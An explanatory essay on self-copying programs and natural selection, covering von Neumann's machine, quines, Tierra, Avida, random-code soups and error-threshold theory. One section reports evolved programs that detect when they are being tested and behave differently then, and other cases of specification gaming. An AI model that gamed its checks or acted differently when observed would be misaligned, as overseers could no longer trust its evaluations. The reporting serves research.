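# Self-copying programs under selection, and the analogy to AI systems

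## What a self-copying program is and what selection needs

A self-copying program is code that produces a working copy of itself when it runs. If the copies sometimes differ and the differences affect how many copies each one leaves, a population of these programs evolves by natural selection, as animals and plants do. Researchers first ran experiments of this kind in the 1950s. People now also use the theory behind them in arguments about things that people copy and alter, such as ideas, software and AI models, whose behaviour depends on large files of numbers called weights.

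The central difficulty is copying accuracy. If a program of 100 instructions copies itself one instruction at a time and gets one in a hundred wrong, only about 37 of every 100 copies will be exact. Most random changes to working code do harm, so many of the other copies will run badly or not at all. If the program copied itself perfectly, every descendant would be identical to the first, and no later generation could do anything new. A line of programs can therefore improve only if its copying is accurate enough to preserve what works but still makes enough errors to produce something better.

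### A description with two uses

How a machine could copy itself was once an open question. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, and a machine that contained a full plan of itself would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann described a solution in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture published in 1951.

His imagined machine floats in a reservoir full of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds, and has three components. A is a builder. It takes an instruction that describes some machine and assembles that machine from the loose parts. B is a copier, which duplicates any instruction the way an office machine duplicates punched tape, without acting on what the tape describes. C is a controller that sets the other two to work in the right order. Call the three together D, write an instruction that describes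 D, and insert it into D. The machine then reproduces in three steps:

1. C makes A build what the instruction describes. The result is a second D, with an empty slot where its own instruction belongs.
2. C makes B copy the instruction and puts the copy into the slot.
3. C releases the new machine, which now has everything it needs to repeat the process.

There is no regress, because the instruction describes D and the slot but not the slot's contents. Copying fills the slot without needing a description of what goes in it. The builder interprets the tape, while the copier reproduces it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use of one tape as the fundamental feature of the design.

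The same double use explains heredity. If the machine survives damage to its body, the damage does not reach its offspring, because A builds them from an intact instruction. When the instruction itself changes, A builds the altered machine and B copies the altered text, so the offspring has both the new trait and the means to pass it on. Von Neumann saw that most such changes would be lethal, because they would break the builder, the copier or the controller. He therefore added to the instruction a description of a further device, F, which the machine builds in addition to its offspring. A change that turns F into some other device F′ leaves reproduction intact and alters only the by-product. He compared the instruction to a gene, but noted that a natural gene probably holds general cues, while his instruction holds a complete description.

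Von Neumann later worked the scheme out in detail for a grid of cells, each in one of a small number of states. A single machine with its tape would have filled about 200,000 cells, far more than computers of the time could handle. In 1995, Umberto Pesavento presented the first working version, somewhat simplified, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

A much smaller example fits on one line. A quine is a program that prints its own text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give one in the programming language Python which, without an optional label, reads:

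```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text between the quotation marks is the description, and it serves as the program's genome, the string that a replicator passes on. The command at the end uses it twice. It prints the description as working code, and it replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of the same text, which it doesn't interpret. In the code, the doubled percent sign becomes a single one. The output is the original line, character for character.

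Mutations behave in the quine as they do in von Neumann's machine. Adding the remark `# v2`, which Python ignores, just before the closing quotation mark makes the program print a line that has the remark in two places, inside the description and after the final command. That line then prints an exact copy of itself. If the remark is added only at the end of the original line, outside the quotation marks, the output lacks it, so the change is not inherited. If the word `print` is deleted from inside the quotation marks, the parent produces one offspring that runs and prints nothing.

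A quine needs an interpreter to run it and someone to start the printed copy, so "self-copying" is a matter of degree. Genes also depend on a great deal of cellular machinery. The International Society for Artificial Life suggests asking, as a practical test, whether a mutation could make the thing unable to replicate. A quine passes this test, but a photograph on a disk fails because no change to the picture stops the operating system from copying the file. Digital organisms, the self-copying programs that compete for memory or processor time in closed computer worlds, usually pass too. In Avida, one such world, the genome is a list of instructions, including those that copy the list line by line into another stretch of memory. The same list is both run as instructions and copied as text, so it serves both of von Neumann's uses.

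### What has to be true for a population to evolve

Copying alone isn't enough to count as self-reproduction. Crystals grow by repeating their own structure, but nobody thinks of them as living things that reproduce. Von Neumann addressed this by counting a process as self-reproduction only if it includes "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations", as quoted in Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) uses "self-replication" for making identical copies and "self-reproduction" for copying that allows heritable variation.

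The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Individuals in the population differ (variation).
- Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
- Parents and offspring resemble each other in what they contribute to later generations (heredity).

Fitness here means the average number of offspring that can themselves reproduce. Lewontin stressed that the conditions for selection are general. They require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so genes, cytoplasm and culture all qualify. They do not require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

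He also described an experiment that is close to a chemical version of the self-copying program. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of its building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes, and some of the resulting mutants were copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. When the chemical was present, this mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, but both doubled every minute without the chemical. The mutant therefore had an advantage only when the chemical was present, and fitness in general depends on the environment in this way.

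Lewontin's later wording, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, overstates the case by calling the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient". The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, collected counterexamples, one of which is important for programs. Suppose two variants both split into two copies, but one takes a day and the other takes two days. Each individual leaves the same number of offspring, yet after ten days the fast variant has multiplied 1,024-fold and the slow one 32-fold. Counting offspring therefore gives the right answer only over a fixed period, and a program that gains only speed can take over a population.

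Richard Dawkins defined a replicator in 1982 as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). He wanted a broader word than "gene" that would also cover the ideas and habits he called memes. On his account, good replicators have longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. By longevity he chiefly meant that the type persists through its copies, since no single molecule of DNA lasts long. Fecundity is the rate at which copies appear. Copying fidelity is accuracy, measured as the probability that an offspring matches its parent exactly. Evolution also requires a replicator to pass its own peculiarities on to its copies, because otherwise an improved version would have ordinary offspring. Lewontin's heredity condition includes this requirement, but Dawkins's short definition does not.

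Godfrey-Smith thinks selection does not need replicators. Height can evolve if tall parents have children who are taller than average, even if no structure is passed on intact. Offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation, but there is no fixed threshold of fidelity. He is right about the general theory, but programs and files are strings of symbols whose copies either match or do not. Dawkins's vocabulary therefore fits them well, and an experimenter can set their copying fidelity.

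### Two ways of staying faithful to an original

A lineage is a replicator and all its descendants. It can stay close to its starting point either because copying is accurate or because purifying selection removes faulty copies.

Suppose that 90% of copies are exact and nothing removes the faulty ones. After ten rounds of copying, about 35% of the descendants have no errors, and the figure keeps falling. Now suppose that faulty copies cannot reproduce and that each sound program makes two copies before it disappears. On average, 1.8 of the two are exact, so the population grows. After ten generations, 90% of the newest programs still match the original, even though copying is no more accurate than before.

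Purifying selection removes some offspring, so programs must make extra copies to keep the population from shrinking. If each program could make only one copy, the same 90% fidelity would shrink the population by a tenth in every generation until it died out. Purifying selection also preserves only what affects reproduction. It would not remove the harmless remark in the quine or any later changes to that remark. Biologists use the term drift for changes that selection does not act on, or acts on too weakly to prevent. Accurate copying preserves the whole text, whether useful or not, including any mistakes already in it. A lineage maintained by accurate copying and one maintained by purifying selection could look equally stable for a while, but if selection were relaxed, only the accurate copier would stay the same.

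According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist George Williams defined a gene in 1966 as any hereditary information for which selection, for or against, is several or many times as strong as the information's own rate of change. The definition does not mention DNA, so a string of code could satisfy it.

### Selection and copying error in one equation

The Price equation, which bears the name of George Price, puts the two forces side by side. In words, the change in the average of some trait from one generation to the next is the effect of selection plus the effect of imperfect transmission. In symbols:

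**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)**

Here z is any numerical trait of an individual, and z̄ is its average over the population. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's fitness divided by the average fitness. The first term is the covariance of fitness with the trait, which is positive when individuals with higher z tend to leave more offspring. In the second term, Δz is the average value among a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value. E_w is an average over parents weighted by fitness, because a prolific parent's copying errors appear in more offspring.

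In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives the equation by taking the two steps in turn, and a small example can follow the same order. Two variants each make up half of a population. The better variant has fitness 1.2 and the worse 0.8, so the average fitness is 1.0. Let z be 1 for the better variant and 0 for the worse, so z̄ is the better variant's share of the population.

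Selection raises the better variant's share from 0.50 to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60, so the first term is +0.10. Copying errors turn one in ten copies of the better variant into the worse one, while the worse variant always copies accurately. The second term is therefore 0.60 × (−0.10) = −0.06, which cancels more than half of the gain from selection and leaves the share at 0.54.

If the same rates continue, the share rises more and more slowly and settles at 0.70, where selection adds about 0.078 in each generation and copying error removes the same amount. The population then stops changing, even though all three of Lewontin's conditions still hold, since the variants differ, the differences are largely heritable and one variant reproduces faster. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case of this type, which he credits to Robert Brandon. In that case, wealth is heritable and wealthier people tend to have more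 children, but the children tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents, and the two tendencies cancel.

The equation describes change in any population, whatever the cause, but it can't be used to predict change without the fitnesses and the pattern of errors. The second term is negative in the example because every error is a decay, though in general it can also be zero or positive. Harris expects it to be negative for biological mutation too, because most mutations lower fitness.

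Without copying errors, the second term is zero, and average fitness can only rise or stay level. This result is known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.0 to 1.04 in one generation, compared with 1.016 with the decay. It keeps rising towards 1.2, the fitness of the better variant, and stops there because the population then contains only that variant. A variant with fitness 1.3 could appear only through a copying error.

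## What evolved when programs copied themselves in closed computer worlds

To find out what copying errors can produce, researchers have run populations of digital organisms for thousands of generations.

Each of these experiments runs a simulated computer inside a real one. The simulated computer's memory holds the programs, and its processor runs each of them for a short turn. Every program contains a loop that copies its genome into free memory one instruction at a time. The simulator occasionally mutates a program by changing a symbol at random, and it removes programs when memory runs out. A program that finishes more copies before it is removed has higher fitness, so nobody needs to choose which programs reproduce.

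### From Core War to Tierra

Core War, a programming game from the 1980s, came close to this design. Players write programs that try to disable each other in a shared memory, and some of these programs copy themselves. The biologist Thomas Ray thought the self-copying programs were unlikely to evolve. Ray (1991) points out in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that some versions of the game's language have only ten operations, but each instruction also contains numbers such as memory addresses. This makes about 100 billion instructions possible, while the genetic code has 64 codons for 20 amino acids.

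Coreworld, which Steen Rasmussen and colleagues described in 1990, put random instructions into a shared memory and gave each region a limited supply of energy for running them. According to *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), simple two-instruction replicators often took over. A more complex replicator planted in the memory failed to spread, and its own copying errors eventually drove it to extinction.

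Ray designed his own world, Tierra, to make random changes less destructive. Its language has only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number, so a jump instruction is followed by a short pattern of blank instructions instead of an address. There are two kinds of blank instruction, which can be written as 0 and 1. The system searches nearby memory for the complementary pattern, with 0s and 1s swapped.

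Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program can write only in its own block and the block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run code anywhere. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. It generally removes the oldest first, but programs that cause errors move up the queue.

Mutations have three sources. The system flips one random bit in memory for about every 10,000 instructions it executes, and one bit in the copies for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

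Ray started each run with a single handwritten program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. This ancestor needed 839 steps for its first copy and 813 for each later one. At the error rates he used, copying errors alone would leave about 92 to 97 of every 100 offspring identical to their parent. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs filled the memory and the reaper began killing programs.

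### Parasites and the hosts' responses

Programs that could not copy themselves alone usually appeared within the first few million steps. The ancestor marks the start of its copy procedure with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. One mutation can turn 1100 into 1110. The program then calculates its length as 45 instead of 80 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copy procedure. The offspring can still reproduce if a complete program lies within range of the pattern search, because the search finds the neighbour's copy procedure and the offspring runs it.

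Ray called these programs parasites. They compete with their hosts for space and have less code to copy, but they do not damage the hosts directly. Their advantage shrinks as they spread. When hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copy procedure within range, their failed searches count as errors, and the reaper removes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

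Other programs followed, many of which reproduced in ways that made sense only because of the programs already present:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Ran its own copy procedure |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copy procedure |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, while 45-instruction parasites beside it died out |
| Later parasite | 51 | Persisted alongside resistant hosts |
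| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copied itself and took over the processors of parasites |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Needed a similar program next to it in memory |
| Cheater | 27 | Took over processors as control passed between social programs |

The hyper-parasite in the table differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. It measures its location and length again after every copy. If a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, control never returns to the parasite's code, and the new measurements replace the parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove parasites to extinction, which left populations of closely related programs. Social programs then spread in these populations, perhaps because sharing code with neighbours allowed shorter genomes.

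Parasites also helped more kinds of host survive. Ray turned mutation off and put hosts of 20 different lengths into the same memory. After 30 million steps, only 8 lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite.

### When shorter genomes win

The smallest program to arise in Tierra had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to Messenger, a University of Delaware publication. Whether self-copying programs shrink in this way depends on how the system distributes processor time.

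If every program gets the same number of steps per turn, a short program finishes each copy sooner. Ray could also make a program's share proportional to its length, which removes that advantage, or give long programs more than a proportional share. In the runs with proportional shares, genomes stayed at 80-odd instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. In one run that favoured long programs, genomes grew beyond 23,000 instructions.

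Two populations died out soon after their typical genome length rose to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as genomes grew, and he suspected that hardly any program could still copy itself exactly. At his copying error rates, a 1,000-instruction genome would average 0.4 to 1 error per copy, not counting other sources of mutation.

Avida, a later system by Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and others, made it easier to separate these pressures. In *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, Ofria, Adami and Collier moved programs from a world that rewarded calculations, where they had evolved, to one that rewarded nothing. Every program there received the same processor time, whatever its length or behaviour. Averaged over 100 runs, genomes became shorter and copying became faster as the programs lost instructions that had been useful only in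 the old world.

Ofria and colleagues call this pressure compression selection. Copying an instruction takes time, so a mutant that lacks a useless instruction reproduces slightly sooner than its relatives. The RNA in Spiegelman's test-tube experiment shrank about sevenfold in the same way. Compression selection is weak when copying an extra symbol adds little time, and it can remove only what the current environment makes unnecessary.

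### What changed when tasks earned processor time

Avida also allows external selection, in which the selection criterion is set outside the replicator. The experimenter chooses logical operations, and any program that performs one on the numbers it receives gets extra processor time. The extra time helps the program copy itself, which the operation alone would not do.

Ofria and colleagues started populations from a 20-instruction ancestor and let each grow to 3,600 programs. The system miscopied 0.75% of instructions, so about 86% of the ancestor's offspring would be exact copies. One environment rewarded no operations, another rewarded 10 and a third rewarded 78. The researchers scaled processor time to genome length to cancel selection for shorter genomes.

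Genomes grew longer in the environments that rewarded more operations. Longer programs took more time to copy, but the processor time they gained more than made up for it. Selection had favoured losing instructions when only copying counted, but it now favoured keeping new ones that performed a rewarded operation.

In further runs, the researchers fixed the genome at 100 instructions and compared error rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.5%. Populations with higher error rates evolved greater robustness, meaning that more of the possible mutations left fitness unchanged. Biologists call a related effect survival of the flattest. In all three groups, robustness slowly declined as the programs acquired more functions, because fewer positions in the genome could still change without harm.

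In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami asked whether a population could evolve a function that needs many instructions to work together. They rewarded nine logical operations in 50 populations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match. It evolved in 23 of these populations, but in none of 50 others where the researchers rewarded only EQU.

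The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but those mutations worked only because of many earlier ones. Programs had kept much of the necessary code because it already performed simpler operations that were rewarded with processor time. The experiment therefore shows that selection can build a complex function when the steps towards it are also rewarded, but it gives no reason to expect the function when only the final result is rewarded.

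### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a self-copying program written by a person, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without one. They filled a memory with about 131,000 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in BFF, a variant of a minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions.

In every round, the system joins random pairs of strings end to end, runs each pair as one program, and then separates the halves. Programs can rewrite themselves and their partners, but the system doesn't copy or reward them. If one string happens to contain a working copy loop, running it overwrites the partner with a copy of that string.

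In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over within 16,000 rounds. When the researchers removed random mutation and fixed the sequence of pairings, replicators took over in about 50% of runs. A handwritten replicator placed among random strings took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. Without a handwritten replicator, only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover that early, so few could have contained a successful replicator at the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most replicators came from programs modifying themselves and each other, and that random starting code and mutation played a smaller part.

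Two years later, a Google team that included two of the same researchers revised that conclusion. The original experiment had detected replicators only once they had taken over, so it couldn't separate their origin from their spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test for individual programs. It runs a candidate next to random partners through five successive copies, repeats this in parallel and checks how much of the string survives. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before they found a replicator:

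| How the programs arose | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Pairs of programs running together in BFF | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, bytes in the proportions that BFF writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random strings, about half instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the byte value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each string is 64 bytes long, so a program that reads and writes exactly 64 places apart copies itself into the right position. The results show that interaction has no special power to find replicators, since a simple change in the mixture of bytes outperforms it. The low figures do not mean that blind chance is a better search, because the people who designed the last two mixtures knew what a replicator needs. With all bytes equally likely, chance was about six times slower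 than interaction.

Replicators still need interaction to spread. When Knierim and colleagues limited programs' ability to assemble long strings from pieces joined by earlier copying, replicators still appeared but could not take over.

Replicators do not arise in every language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found none in SUBLEQ, a language with a single type of instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed one of 25 bytes, but none arose there either. When the researchers planted replicators in both languages, they spread quickly, so the obstacle was getting a first replicator to arise. The researchers suspect that length explains much of the difficulty, since the first replicators in other languages were much shorter.

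### How copying methods kept evolving

Programs that arise from random code can also change how they copy themselves. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, using a simulated Z80, a processor design from the 1970s. They began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, spread over 32 grids. In each round, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its bytes replaced at random.

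Each grid had its own task, such as calculating the polynomial n² + n. Before a program could interact with a partner, the system tested it on three inputs. A program that passed had a 100% chance of interacting, minus a deduction for the number of steps it used, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Passing only gave a program more opportunities to run its own copying code.

Two copying methods dominated in turn. The early replicators, called Load–Push, repeat a pair of instructions that writes two bytes at a time into the partner's memory. They need all 32 bytes to make a full copy, which leaves no room for a calculation. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. They were later replaced by replicators based on LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These need only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose after they appeared.

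When Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, LDIR replicators still took over, but more slowly. Paired programs always interacted in these runs, so the delay did not come from a lack of opportunities to copy. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, a longer copying loop based on LDD evolved. It consistently replaced Load–Push when there were tasks, but without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

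Tolerance of mutation helps explain why LDIR replicators spread even without tasks. The researchers put each type of replicator through one, four or eight rounds of mutation and copying, with 100 trials for each combination. They counted a trial as a success if the final program still made an exact copy of itself. LDIR succeeded most often at all three numbers of rounds, followed by LDD and then Load–Push.

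The number of bytes needed for copying explains much of this ranking. The LDIR replicator in the test used 4 of its 32 bytes for copying, so a random change would miss all four 88% of the time. The LDD version used 11, and a change would miss them 66% of the time. Load–Push had no spare bytes. Using fewer bytes to copy therefore protected the replicator and left room for other functions.

The arrangement of the tasks also mattered. When programs could interact only within their own grid, they solved nothing beyond first-order polynomials, the simplest kind. When 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population, code from solved tasks reached other grids, and populations solved harder tasks. As in the EQU experiment, programs solved difficult tasks by building on code from simpler ones.

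Cicala and colleagues also tried a version in which the system copied programs exactly, so the programs didn't need copying code. This version solved more of the hard tasks. Programs that had to evolve their own copying reached solutions by more varied routes, which is relevant to their evolvability, but the variety did not lead to better results.

### When programs met the criterion but not its purpose

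In a minority of runs, the deduction for extra steps led to the evolution of programs that behaved differently during tests than during interactions. The system put the test input into a part of the processor called register D, which was almost always above zero during a test and always zero during an interaction. These programs stopped early when register D was above zero and kept running when it was zero. Larger deductions made this more common.

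Researchers have seen similar results since the early years of digital evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of them. In many of these experiments, a separate algorithm scored the programs and copied those with the best scores, instead of the programs copying themselves. What evolved therefore depended on what the score measured.

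Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, and he scored them by their average speed over the ground. Tall, rigid bodies evolved that fell over, because falling produced a high speed. Researchers trying to repair a faulty sorting program tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. One variant passed by always returning an empty list, which contained nothing out of order. Other researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched a set of stored answers. One variant deleted the answers, and the scoring code then gave full marks to that variant and to others in the population.

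The problem can also lie in the test conditions. In an experiment on learning, researchers presented simulated animals with food and poison, and reassigned which objects were which in every generation so that the animals would have to learn. But food and poison always alternated, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating. This no longer worked when the researchers randomized the order.

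Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises when they selected 32 accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often such mismatches occur. They do believe that these mismatches are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users.

A case from Avida is closer to natural selection because its programs copied themselves. Ofria wanted to study robustness without any improvement in copying speed. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds in the main population stayed level for a while, then rose.

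Ofria's test for faster-copying mutants always used the same input numbers. Some mutants stopped copying when they received those numbers, so they passed the test even though they copied faster everywhere else. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main population. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had an even chance of passing and could still gain speed afterward. Ofria stopped copying speeds from increasing by tracking them along each lineage in the main population and removing any program that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

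## How much copying error selection can repair

Ray suspected that copying errors had wiped out two of his Tierra populations after their genomes had grown. Twenty years earlier, the chemist Manfred Eigen had calculated how long a genome can be before selection can no longer maintain it. He was interested in the error-prone molecules that may have started life, but his calculation also applies to programs because it depends only on an error rate, a genome length and a reproductive advantage.

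### The longest genome that selection can maintain

Suppose that a genome has L symbols and that copying gets each one wrong with probability u. Copying fidelity, Q, is then the probability that all L symbols come out right:

**Q = (1 − u)^L**

For small u, this is very close to e^(−U), where U = uL is the genomic mutation rate, the average number of new mutations per copy.

In Eigen's simplest case, one genome reproduces s times as fast as all the others, which reproduce at the same rate as each other. Call the fast genome the original, and let x be its share of the population. For every mutant's single offspring, an original produces s offspring, of which sQ are exact copies. Its share in the next generation is therefore:

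**x′ = sQx / (1 + (s − 1)x)**

When the original is rare, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, and its share grows by a factor of about sQ per generation. The original can persist only if sQ is greater than 1, which means that its advantage in speed must outweigh its losses to copying error. Taking logarithms turns this condition into a limit on length:

**L < ln(s) / u (approximately)**

The error threshold is the mutation rate at which a genome reaches this limit. Selection can no longer maintain the fittest genome above that rate. Below it, the fittest genome's share of the population settles at (sQ − 1)/(s − 1). When s is 1.5 and Q is 0.9, this gives the 70% share that the better variant reached in the earlier example.

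Take a program of 2,000 symbols that copies one symbol in 10,000 wrongly and reproduces 1.5 times as fast as its mutants. Its copying fidelity is about 0.82, so sQ is about 1.23 and the original persists. It makes up about 46% of the population. With the same error rate and advantage, the longest genome that selection can maintain has about 4,050 symbols:

| Genome length | Exact copies | Original's share of the population |
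|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 46% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 4,000 | 67% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 0% |

The original's share shrinks steadily until it reaches zero. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, stress this because the usual name for crossing the threshold, "error catastrophe", suggests a sudden collapse. Even well below the threshold, most of the population can be mutants. Eigen and Peter Schuster later called this cloud of related genomes a quasispecies, which gave the theory its name.

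Even below the threshold, mutations reduce average fitness. In the 2,000-symbol example, it is about 1.23, compared with 1.5 without errors. This 18% loss is the mutation load. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, notes that the load is often close to 1 − e^(−U), which does not depend on how harmful the mutations are. Severe mutations disappear quickly, while mild ones last longer and accumulate in more individuals, so the total loss of fitness is similar.

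Halving the error rate doubles the maximum length. Doubling the advantage from 1.5 to 3 raises it from about 4,050 to 11,000 symbols, but each further doubling adds just 6,900, so accurate copying is the more effective way to support a long genome. For molecules without error correction, *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives error rates of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which limit length to roughly 100 to 1,000 symbols. This limit created a paradox for Eigen's account of early life because, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains, such short genomes could not encode the error-correcting enzymes that longer ones would need.

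The formula depends on several assumptions. One genome is fitter than all its mutants, which are equally fit. No mutant changes back into the original. This is nearly true of long genomes, because a copying error would have to restore the exact symbol that had changed. The population is so large that chance has no effect.

Wilke's paper also states that the theory's conclusions do not apply when a genome's fitness depends on which mutants are common. They therefore do not apply directly to Tierra's hosts and parasites.

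### When a slower type wins

Eigen's formula treats every copying error as a loss, but some errors don't affect fitness. Ofria and Adami's *Evolution of Genetic Organization in Digital Organisms* therefore calculates a second kind of fidelity for Avida programs, the probability that an offspring is either identical to its parent or equally fit. If half of all mutations are harmless, the effective error rate is u/2, and the maximum length in the example above would double to about 8,100 symbols.

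A robust program can therefore outcompete a faster one. Suppose that a fast type makes 2 copies per generation and that every mutation ruins it. A slower type makes 1.5 copies, but half of its mutations are harmless. A copy escapes harmful mutation with probability e^(−U) in the fast type and e^(−U/2) in the slow one. The number of sound copies per program is then 2e^(−U) for the fast type and 1.5e^(−U/2) for the slow one. The two are equal when U is about 0.58:

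| Mutations per copy (U) | Sound copies, fast type | Sound copies, robust type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.64 | 1.36 | The fast type wins |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.11 | The robust type wins |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.96 | Both die out |

This effect is called survival of the flattest. The name comes from picturing fitness as a landscape, where each possible genome has a position and the height of the ground there is its fitness. The fast type is on a high, narrow peak, so most mutations lower its fitness. The robust type is on a lower plateau, where many mutations leave its fitness unchanged.

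The last row of the table shows a separate limit. Bull and colleagues distinguish the error threshold, at which one type displaces another, from the extinction threshold, at which even the best type makes fewer than one sound copy of itself on average. In the example, the robust type displaces the fast one at a mutation rate of 0.58, and the population dies out above about 0.81. Ray's explanation for the Tierra extinctions concerns the extinction threshold.

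Eigen's threshold is closely related to survival of the flattest. The mutants in Eigen's model copy themselves slowly, but they all have the same fitness, so they are completely robust to further mutations. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) uses a very simple model to show that the threshold is the error rate at which the mutants' selective disadvantage falls to zero. Above the threshold, selection favours the mutants.

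A population can also cross several thresholds in turn. Bull and colleagues modelled a genome of 40 symbols whose fitness fell in steps as errors accumulated. At low mutation rates, selection maintained the perfect genome. As the rate rose, the population moved to a plateau of genomes with 5 to 14 errors, and later to one with 15 to 31. It skipped the plateau with 1 to 4 errors, which was too narrow for its fitness advantage to hold the population there. Crossing a threshold therefore need not destroy everything in a genome. If some symbols contributed more to fitness than others, the population would lose those that contributed little while selection continued to maintain those that contributed more.

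Harris finds in an appendix that flatness has the same effect when inherited traits are continuous quantities, rather than strings of symbols, and mutations shift them by random amounts. In a similar model, *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) shows that a population on a very high peak can die out if the peak is too steep for its mutation rate.

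### The test in Avida

Wilke, Wang and colleagues tested the prediction with self-copying programs in *Evolution of Digital Organisms at High Mutation Rates Leads to Survival of the Flattest* (2001). They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

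The researchers then made the two programs in each of those 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough, even though the researchers had chosen pairs in which it had a large handicap. The programs from the high-mutation populations were also more robust, as the theory predicts.

Eigen's equations describe infinite populations, so the effect might have appeared only in populations too large for a real experiment. According to Wilke's 2005 review, Comas and colleagues repeated the competition with different population sizes and found that size had little influence on the mutation rate at which the slower program began to win. The effect appeared consistently even with 250 programs. Theory and simulations suggest that it becomes important when the mutation rate multiplied by the effective population size is well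 above 1, which a population of 250 can easily achieve.

Robustness and short genomes both protect against copying error, but they can conflict. Ofria and Adami let some Avida programs run two parts of their code at the same time. These programs often used the same instructions for two purposes, which fit more functions into a shorter genome. A mutation in the shared code was harmless only if it was harmless to both uses. As a result, mutations in shared code were only 53% to 56% as likely to be harmless as mutations in single-use code, and these populations adapted more slowly.

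### What chance adds in finite populations

A genome below the error threshold persists indefinitely in an infinite population, but a finite population can lose it by chance. In the earlier example, the 4,000-symbol original has about 11 copies in a population of 1,000. Random differences in how many exact copies they leave could easily reduce that number to zero. The 2,000-symbol original has about 456 copies, so it is much less likely to be lost.

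If no mutation restores the original genome, its loss is permanent. Chance can then also remove the remaining genomes with the fewest harmful mutations. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. It is a ratchet because each loss adds to the minimum number of harmful mutations that every genome carries. The process is especially likely when mutations are only mildly harmful, because selection removes their carriers slowly and the best genomes are rarer to begin with.

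Wilke explains that the ratchet, unlike the error threshold, disappears as the population becomes infinitely large. A finite population can therefore deteriorate through the ratchet even when its mutation rate is well below the threshold.

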